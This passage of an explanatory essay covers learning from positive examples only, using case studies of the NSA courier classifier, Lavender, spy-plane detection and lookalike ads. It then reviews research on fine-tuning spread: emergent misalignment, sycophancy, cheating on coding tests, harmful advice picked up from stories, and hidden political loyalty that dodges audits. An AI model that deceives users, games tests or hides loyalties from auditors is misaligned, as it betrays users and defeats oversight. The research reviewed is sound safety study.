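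The third row shows that errors can depend on the features and still be almost harmless. Kim and colleagues placed those errors on cases that were unusual for their category, but spread them fairly evenly over the other categories. The language model's errors, by contrast, fell into a few plausible categories, and it tended to mislabel the same cases each time. Errors on cases that were already difficult for a trained network were also not the worst kind. Such cases lie close to the boundary, and Kim and colleagues suggest that changing their labels may not move it far.

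Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, studied methods for coping with wrong labels. They degraded photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, had four networks label the degraded versions, and attached those labels to the original photographs. They compared the resulting data set with an existing one in which imperfect networks had labeled clear photographs. In both data sets the errors depend on the image, and in the settings below 47% to 49% of the labels were wrong.

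| Training method | Weak labelers, clear images | Labels from low-contrast images | Labels from grainy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 59.1% | 60.6% |
| Co-Teaching | 65.8% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| DivideMix | 57.8% | 45.2% | 45.8% |

Co-Teaching and DivideMix build on the finding that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. They treat examples that the network fits poorly as probably mislabeled. In the grainy images, many different things looked like frogs. The share of "frog" labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. When so many mistakes are similar, they form a pattern that a network can learn as easily as the true one. The two methods then keep the wrong labels and may discard correct ones.

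At error rates of about 10% and 20%, the two kinds of noise had similar effects, so the structure of the errors mattered only when errors were very common. Both studies measure accuracy over several categories, each with its own labeled examples. A learner with a short list of positives and no confirmed negatives has less correct data to offset a cluster of mistakes.

### How many look-alikes does it take?

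A single example can abruptly move the boundary drawn by the Bayesian learner described earlier, which favours small concepts. In its basic form, the learner discards any hypothesis that leaves out an example, so one journalist on the list would eliminate "couriers only". Suppose instead that each example has a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake, drawn at random from all phone users. Each cardless traveller on the list then multiplies the odds of "couriers only" over "couriers and journalists" by about 3, while each journalist divides them by about 3,000, because a random mistake would hardly ever pick someone who travels exactly like a courier.

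If the list has 90 couriers and 10 journalists, the evidence still favours the smaller concept by about 140 million to one. If it has 87 couriers and 13 journalists, the evidence favours the larger concept by about 5,000 to one, and the learner accepts all 2,000 journalists.

A learner that expected the mistakes to be journalists would favour "couriers only" for much longer, until the list contained 37 journalists. This expectation is often realistic, since an investigator is far more likely to mistake a journalist for a courier than to make that mistake about someone who never leaves home. If the 13 mistakes were people who stay at home, both hypotheses would explain them equally well, and the odds in favour of "couriers only" would be more than 10⁴¹ to one.

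## What has happened when people were sorted by their likeness to known cases?

The agency searching for couriers has a real counterpart in the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In 2012, its analysts tried to find Al Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan from their phone use. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later leaked the slides describing the experiment, and The Intercept published them in *SKYNET* (2015).

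### Seven phones out of 55 million

The analysts started with seven phones they believed belonged to couriers for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. They searched for similar phones among the about 55 million that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They described each phone by 80 features of its movements and calls. According to The Intercept (2015), a second NSA presentation lists some of the behaviour that interested them, including frequent changes of SIM card, overnight trips and only receiving calls.

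The analysts had no confirmed negatives, so they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. To test a classifier, they held back one of the seven courier phones, trained on the other six, and checked how the held-back phone scored against the random ones. They repeated this for each of the seven.

The analysts' first classifier averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. It did much worse when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the NSA's allies. The earlier comparison presumably included many phones that were easy to tell from a courier's.

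They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, learned from a different random part of the data. The table shows the share of random phones that each classifier accepted when its cut-off was set to accept half the courier phones.

| Classifier | Random phones accepted | Equivalent among 55 million | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
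|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 50% | 27,500,000 | 0.64 on average |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 | Not given |
| Random forest, seven courier phones | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, with extra courier phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The extra phones came from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The analysts kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they chose examples by the same behaviour that the classifier was meant to find. A courier whose travel looked ordinary was unlikely to be included.

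The percentages are also based on very few cases. Eight phones are 0.008% of 100,000, and half of seven couriers is three or four. Even if the seven couriers were typical, finding three or four of them is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not estimate. If couriers used 1,000 of the 55 million phones, the best classifier would find 500 of them among the 4,400 it accepted, a precision of 11%. The version trained on seven phones would find 500 among 99,000, or 0.5%. If couriers used only 100 phones, the best classifier's precision would be about 1%.

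### What random phones cannot test

Treating random phones as non-targets did little harm in itself, because a sample of 100,000 would include hardly any couriers. But such a sample also includes few non-couriers who resemble couriers, so it is as weak for testing a classifier as for training one.

If 2,000 people in Pakistan travelled and used their phones exactly as couriers do, about four of them would be in the random sample. A classifier that accepted all four, and no one else in it, would have a false-alarm rate of 0.004%, half the rate in the NSA's best result. The classifier could therefore be wrong about every one of these look-alikes and still do as well on this test as the slides report. A larger random sample would measure the rate more precisely but would not raise it. To find out how the classifier treats look-alikes, the analysts would have had to collect some and test it on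 them.

As another check, the analysts counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA was already watching. They found 21, about 33 times as many as in a random 500, and took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". But the agency watched people for many reasons. The part of the list that The Intercept could see included people with supposed links to Al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The check shows that the classifier picked out people who interested the agency, which is a much broader concept than couriers. It doesn't establish the status of the other 479 phones.

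### The bureau chief

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide describes him as a member of Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and says he works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan denied belonging to either organisation. He had reported on Al Qaeda and the Taliban for years and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said that a journalist's job was to reach out to everybody and that he had never hidden his interviews. He was unlikely to be the only such case, since journalists in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants, according to the press-freedom group CPJ (2015).

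Zaidan was under suspicion before the classifier scored him. The slide gives his number on a US terrorism watch list, so, as The Intercept notes, the government probably had a file on him. The analysts presented his high score as a success because it agreed with that earlier label. But the presentation contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it. If the label was based on Zaidan's contacts and travel, the agreement is very weak evidence that the classifier was right, since it used much the same information.

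Whether the match was an error also depends on the target concept, which could have been anyone in regular contact with Al Qaeda's leaders or only the organisation's own messengers. Zaidan fit the first description, but there is no public evidence that he fit the second.

### Did the scores lead to any strikes?

In 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup suggested in Ars Technica that the program might have mislabeled thousands of innocent people as terrorists, possibly resulting in their deaths. They cited the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 and a remark by Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, that "we kill people based on metadata".

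None of this connects the classifier to a strike. Hayden was speaking about metadata in general, and the slides call their findings "preliminary" and say much work remains. The slides describe a search for couriers, whom an agency may prefer to follow rather than kill. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by following one. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of the Guardian also disputed the press accounts. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm more likely had an advisory role, though he too was guessing.

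The technical criticism holds whatever the NSA did with the results. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the training set was unrepresentative and too small, and the testing was inadequate.

### Lavender

Far less is public about Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

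The firmest evidence concerns a tool that may or may not be Lavender. In February 2023 an officer identified as Colonel Yoav, who commanded the AI centre of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that he described a system that takes a list of "previously incriminated people" and finds other dangerous people. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. He also said the unit's AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021.

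Human Rights Watch concludes that this system used PU learning and believes that it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Both are inferences. The first is plausible because the system starts from a list of known cases and searches a population whose status is mostly unknown, but the talk does not establish how the system treated the unlabeled people during training. Human Rights Watch also could not document when or where the army used the tools. It says that PU learning relies heavily on guesswork when applied to a large population. That is too sweeping for the method in general, which has guarantees when the known positives are typical and the class prior is known. But nothing public suggests that the army could count on either condition.

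The most detailed claims come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

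Three of the reported details bear directly on the boundary:

- One officer said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, whom it now wanted Lavender to find. If so, the known cases were probably untypical of the people the army was looking for.
- A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to select other civilians who communicated in similar ways.
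- Several sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communication patterns resembled those of known operatives.

The second detail describes the most harmful kind of label noise, in which errors cluster in a recognisable group. But one officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Improving the learned boundary would not correct these mistakes, because the classifier could be right about the phone's earlier user and the army would still bomb the wrong person.

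### What an error rate of 10% means

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war, army intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender system had selected, and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The magazine's sources said that the army then let officers act on the list without checking why Lavender had chosen each person. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was a man.

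This test was better than the NSA's in one respect, because it measured precision directly by investigating people the classifier had accepted. According to an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the 10% error rate means that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians (10% of 37,000 is 3,700).

If the figure is accurate, those 3,700 people are about 0.16% of Gaza's population, close to the 0.18% of random phones that the NSA's first random forest accepted. Precision could still be 90% because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

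However, the 10% error rate may not apply to the whole list, because precision measured at one threshold does not carry over to a lower one. One officer said that the number of targets rose and fell with the threshold, and that a lower threshold brought in civil defence workers and police. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff had drawn their sample from a list of 20,000, and that a lower threshold later added 17,000 people, 30% of whom were not militants. The longer list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19%.

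The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it without fighting in its military wing. If the staff used the loose definition that reportedly shaped the training data, they could have marked a civil defence worker as a correct match. This kind of check cannot reveal an error that the checkers share with the people who chose the examples.

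### The army's denial

The army rejects this account. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, reports that the army, in a statement to the Guardian, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. Meyer adds that his magazine, Fortune, could not verify the accounts of +972's sources.

In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says Lavender is not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack, and that inclusion in it is never enough on its own to identify a target. Under the army's procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

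The sources say human review had become a formality in practice, so written procedures cannot settle that part of the dispute. The army's broader denial is also hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk, unless the army distinguishes between suggesting a person to an analyst and identifying that person as a terrorist. The claims about the training data, the threshold and the error rate come from anonymous officers, and they remain allegations until an outsider can inspect the system or its records.

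### Spy planes and skydivers

Journalists at BuzzFeed News used almost the same method as the NSA, but published how they did it and what they found. CJR's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017) describes their search for aircraft that were secretly watching people in the United States.

They started with almost 100 planes that they had already linked to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and drew 500 other aircraft at random for comparison. They then trained a random forest on features such as speed, altitude, length of flight and turning rate, and used it to score almost 20,000 planes from four months of flight-tracking data. Surveillance planes tend to fly in tight circles, so turning rates had the most weight in the model.

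The search found planes operated by the US Marshals, by local police and by a military contractor that tracks suspected terrorists in Africa. Several belonged to front companies. But it also flagged skydiving planes, which circle over a small area too. The 500 random aircraft probably included too few skydiving planes for the model to learn the difference.

The reporters treated a high score as a reason to investigate. Judging by their codes, one plane that the model flagged was a powered parachute and another was a photographer's small drone. Registration histories and flight paths showed that both were Air Force spy planes still transmitting codes from old civilian registrations. In another case, the head of a company called SciFly said that its plane had been watching porpoises near San Francisco. But most of the circling was over land, and US Special Operations Command later confirmed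 that the flights supported military training.

Some spread beyond the positive examples was useful here, because all the known planes belonged to two federal departments and the reporters also wanted to find other operators. The method could miss surveillance planes that flew differently from those of the FBI, and it had little data on some others. In 2014 the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the aviation authorities to remove 95 of its aircraft from the data they supplied to tracking websites. The reporters could check the planes they found, but they had no comparable way to count the ones they missed.

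### Audiences that resemble a customer list

Advertisers sort people by likeness far more routinely. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people and receive a larger audience with "common qualities". The advertiser set the size of this audience, from 1% to 10% of a country's users. The boundary therefore extended until it contained that many people, regardless of how many would be interested in the product.

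In 2018, housing campaigners sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement the next year, the company introduced a version called Special Ad Audiences for housing, credit and job ads. It worked the same way but ignored age, gender, postcode and several other fields in users' profiles.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less skewed. They built source audiences of 10,000 people from public voter records, so they knew everyone's gender and age. They ran the same advertisement through both tools and recorded who saw it.

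When the source audience was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the original tool and 91.2% of those who saw it through the version that ignored gender. When the source audience was all men, men made up over 99% with the original tool and over 95% with the other version. The results for age were similar. When everyone in the source audience was between 18 and 24, the average age of the people reached was 21.9 with either tool.

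Removing the gender field made little difference because other features, such as what people do online, vary with gender. A learner can combine them to recover most of the missing information.

These figures describe who saw the ad, which also depends on how Facebook delivers ads within an audience. With the original tool, a source audience split evenly between men and women still produced about 70% men. But both tools used the same delivery system, so delivery cannot explain why their results were so alike.

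A more realistic test used Facebook's own employees as the source audience, as a company might if it wanted to recruit people similar to its staff. The resulting audience skewed heavily towards men aged 25 to 34. The tool had found people like those on the list, as it was supposed to, and Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they do not think Facebook built it incorrectly or broke the settlement.

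The US government also sued. Under a settlement the Justice Department announced in June 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. Withdrawing the tool was Meta's remedy for the skew that came from the source list. Meta also developed the Variance Reduction System to reduce racial and other disparities between the audience an advertiser selects for a housing ad and the people who see it.

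### Which assumption failed?

The NSA and BuzzFeed News both assumed that non-members would behave differently from members. Journalists and skydiving pilots behaved like members, and a random sample of negatives was unlikely to include them. A reporter could rule out a skydiving plane by looking up its owner, but the NSA's analysts judged their results by whether they matched people the agency already suspected.

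If the officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender first went wrong because its list of known operatives included people who were not militants. The known operatives were probably also untypical of the junior ones the army wanted to find. Lookalike audiences went wrong even when the labels were correct. Everyone on a company's list of employees is an employee, but the list depends on past hiring, and the tool treats the people on it as typical of everyone the company could hire.

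## How do language models carry a trained behaviour to neighbouring cases?

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually supply only positive examples, like an employer who uploads a staff list to find similar people. They collect prompts, choose a response the model should give to each, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more likely. The penalty is −ln p, as for the yes-or-no network, but p is now the probability that the model gives the chosen response after the prompt.

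This penalty depends only on the prompts in the data. If they all ask about medicine, the model's answers about cooking do not affect it. But the same weights produce every answer, so changing them for medical questions can change the answers about cooking too. Because probabilities sum to one, making one response more likely makes others less likely, but only after the same prompt, so this does not constrain the answers about cooking.

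A set of responses to imitate gives a model only positive examples of where a behaviour belongs. The concept the model has to learn is the set of situations in which the developer wants that behaviour. Suppose a developer supplies 6,000 cautious answers to medical questions. The rules "be cautious about medicine", "be cautious about anything dangerous" and "be cautious about everything" all fit these answers equally well. Developers rely on the behaviour spreading to some new situations, since nobody can write an example for every request, but the examples do not determine how far it spreads.

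### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a case in which a behaviour spread much further than its training data would suggest. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each response contained code with a security flaw, which the user had not asked for and the response did not mention. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model is one that acts against the aims its developers meant it to have.)

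Fine-tuning a model on requests paired with insecure code made it broadly misaligned, but pairing the same requests with secure code did not, so neither the topic nor fine-tuning itself can explain the change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and 23.1 points on a test of deception.

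Fine-tuning on wrong answers in areas other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight such areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 data sets that researchers had reported to cause the effect by November 2026.

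The strength of this spread depends on the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained four large models on insecure code, and all four then gave less aligned answers. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce the effect that found it consistently in only two of 12 models with public weights. Incidental features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. With lengths matched, the researchers could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again.

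### Why a narrow flaw becomes a bad character

The examples fit "put security flaws into code" as well as they fit "be malicious". Wang and colleagues attribute the broader result to what the model had learned beforehand. Its original training text contains the words of many kinds of people, including villains, and the model has internal features that represent such characters. Training strengthens a villainous feature because doing so makes every bad answer in the data more likely. The same feature also influences answers to unrelated questions. The image and phone-record classifiers similarly rely on whichever feature reduces the penalty soonest.

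To test the explanation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. One, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

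In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

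If character spreads, then examples that openly express a character should spread further than examples that are only wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had a model answer ordinary questions in an evil character, then fine-tuned two fairly small models on those answers. This caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning on wrong advice, which had almost no effect. Wrong advice did have a large effect on GPT-4o, so small models may be less likely to infer a bad character from mistakes alone.

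### The same code with an innocent reason

In a second comparison, Betley's team kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Only the requests had changed, so the difference must have come from them. The team suggested that a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a legitimate purpose, so training on it need not strengthen a malicious character.

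The stated purpose did not remove the effect completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and then put the test questions into messages that resembled the training prompts, with a mention of a class and of legitimate purposes. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when they asked the questions plainly. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so this remainder also varies between models. What GPT-4.1 had learned was a boundary drawn around messages that look like the training prompts, including messages in which nobody asked for anything flawed. (Developers now use a related technique, the inoculation prompt, to limit spread on purpose.)

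### How many bad examples does it take?

Real training sets are more likely to contain a minority of bad responses than only bad ones, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect responses in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code responses were insecure, but 25% was enough when the incorrect responses were subtly wrong health advice. The toxic-persona feature became more active when 5% of the responses were incorrect, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

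Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o. For finance, health and law, they saw a clear effect on moral questions only when more than 75% of the training answers were wrong, and for code they saw none in any mixture. They describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another, so the paper can't support a safe limit.

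There may be no single limit, because bad examples differ in how much harm they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated the influence of individual training examples and trained models on selected portions of the bad ones. One selection of 5% produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, and another of the same size produced 20%.

A low rate on standard questions can also mean that the behaviour has spread to cases those questions don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the model the usual test questions, with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to format its answer as Python text.

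| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations worked as negative examples because they taught the model how to behave in ordinary conversation. But they were easy negatives, like the random phones that the NSA's analysts compared with couriers' phones. None of them looked like a coding task, so they didn't teach the model to behave well in conversations that did.

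Harder negatives reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish. Afterwards the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes had ruled out "poison every dish" and "be malicious everywhere", but not "be malicious about anything to do with the sea".

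### A straight line between two rates

In all these experiments, researchers learned how far a behaviour had spread only by testing for it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether how often a model shows a behaviour in the training subject predicts how often it does so in other subjects. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights either to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with the user (sycophancy). The training questions all came from one subject, such as medicine. The researchers then used another language model to measure what share of the fine-tuned model's answers showed the behaviour, in that subject and in others. They repeated this with many training settings, so that some models hardly learned the behaviour and others showed it nearly always.

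Call the rate in the training subject p_in and the rate in another subject p_out. Plotted against each other, the two rates form a curve, which becomes roughly a straight line after a probit transformation. This replaces each rate with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for the transformation, the relation is

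Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and α determines the rate outside when the rate inside is 50%. The table shows two example lines with made-up values, both using α = −0.8.

| Rate in the training subject | Rate in another subject, β = 0.6 | Rate in another subject, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
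| 90% | 49% | 39% |
| 99% | 72% | 55% |

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 14 pairs of subjects in their main analysis, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy. Each pair had its own line, and the pair's results from all five models and all the training settings fell close to it. In every pair, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates. Four further pairs for sycophancy gave similar results.

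A developer could therefore estimate the spread from the training subject alone, if someone had already measured the line for that pair of subjects. The researchers checked this by fitting each line to four of the models and predicting the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell slight spread from severe spread, but some predictions were much worse. For example, after training on extreme sports, unsafe medical advice in OLMo-3-7B rose with a slope of only 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

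The lines describe a milder kind of spread than praising Nazis. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs under two sets of instructions. It classed 25.4% as unsafe under their own instructions, but only 4.3% as misaligned under those from Betley's experiments. The models mostly carried careless advice, without obvious malice, from one subject to another. The relation was still close to a straight line under Betley's stricter grading.

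### Which training choices change the slope?

Weight decay and low-rank updates are standard ways to keep a model from changing too much, but neither confined a behaviour to the training subject. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and low-rank updates restrict the changes to simple patterns that take far fewer numbers to describe. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models, neither the choice between low-rank and full updates nor the level of weight decay changed the slope for unsafe advice by more than 0.13.

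A lower learning rate or shorter training reduced the spread, but mostly because the model learned less of the behaviour. The relationship between how much it learned and how far the behaviour spread stayed the same. Raising a classifier's cut-off has a similar effect, since it reduces false positives but also rejects more true members. Improving on this trade-off requires better features for a classifier and, for a fine-tuned model, less spread at the same level of learning.

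Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope of the line for unsafe advice by training only three neighbouring layers of a language model and leaving the rest unchanged. The models they used had between 28 and 64 layers, which process text in sequence. For the spread from medicine to home repairs, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training the last three gave 0.37. Training the last three gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. In Qwen2.5-14B, it also gave a shallower slope than training the whole model, by a median of 0.28.

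A model with a shallower slope can still show more spread, because its line may start higher. In the table of made-up values, the shallower slope gives more spread when the model has barely learned the behaviour. The researchers therefore matched 302 pairs of training runs that had reached nearly the same rate in the training subject. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points. In pairs where both models showed the behaviour in at least half their answers on the training subject, the median reduction was 28 points.

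The method made no difference to sycophancy. Whichever layers the researchers trained, a model that flattered users about law did so about as often on finance, security or sport. They suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily, so the model responds to new subjects as if they had been in the training data. Sycophantic answers do look much the same in any subject, whereas unsafe medical advice has less in common with unsafe advice about wiring.

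Training only the later layers may also limit how far desirable skills spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the later layers again gave shallower slopes, here for correct answers on other kinds of text and in other languages. Nobody yet knows why the position of the layers matters. Pushing a model's internal activity towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the resulting slopes showed no trend from early to late layers.

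### The prompt in force during training

A behaviour can also spread between contexts while the subject stays the same. Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, such as one telling it to be a helpful assistant or to play a character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy character. The habit spread to the chatbot's other personalities, and it began to mention goblins where they made no sense.

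Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default should therefore change the default persona and affect behaviour in all contexts, whereas training under a prompt that brings out a very different character should mainly change that character.

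They tested this by teaching two models four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong solutions and cheating on coding tests. For each fine-tuned model, they measured the behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default state.

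Behaviours trained under prompts close to the default spread widely. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and the narrowness of the behaviour averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen3-4B learned to cheat under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it cheated on 69.0% of the tests under that prompt and on 69.5% under others. This is unwelcome for developers because such generic prompts are among the most common in fine-tuning.

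A correlation alone could reflect some other difference between the prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance itself. Using ordinary web text, they trained the model to respond under a playful-mentor prompt as it would by default, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the behaviours under that prompt as before. The narrowness of cheating fell from 18.5 points to about zero, and that of agreeing with wrong solutions fell from 26.0 to 5.6. For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so distance explains some behaviours much better than others. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

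### Characters that resemble the assistant

A model can pick up a behaviour from training examples in which the assistant never shows it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples in which the user asks for a story and the model writes one about two people. The fine-tuned models took on the habits of the people in the stories, though they could have learned only that stories should go a certain way.

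In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person gives another good advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the person receiving the advice becomes insulting, and the adviser then switches to subtly harmful advice. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the model gave harmful advice to 16% of the users who insulted it and to none of those who stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of the users who insulted it. The test conversations covered situations that did not appear in the stories, so the model had not simply memorised bad advice.

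The models even picked up preferences that no character expressed in words. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the helpers liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories in which they disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. Its preference for logic puzzles over cosy films and novels shifted in the same direction, although the stories mentioned neither.

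Characters in the training stories influence the assistant more when they resemble it more closely. The researchers wrote 8,000 stories in which half the advisers were helpful and half were dismissive. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second version swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn. The fine-tuned assistant took on the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The pattern reversed when a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, so the model had learned both habits and associated each with a type of character.

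A developer may not be able to guess which resemblances matter. In another set of stories, the two kinds of adviser differed only in the university named on their sweatshirts and coffee cups. The assistant took on the habits of advisers from universities such as Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, and of those from less prestigious universities in 21.7%. Nothing in a normal conversation with the assistant would suggest this difference. However, the stories mentioned these objects five to eight times each, far more often than natural writing would, so the effect of ordinary text may be weaker.

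Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a model trained only on positive examples of favouring one politician also favoured similar politicians. Counter-examples nearly removed this effect.

### Refusing harmless requests

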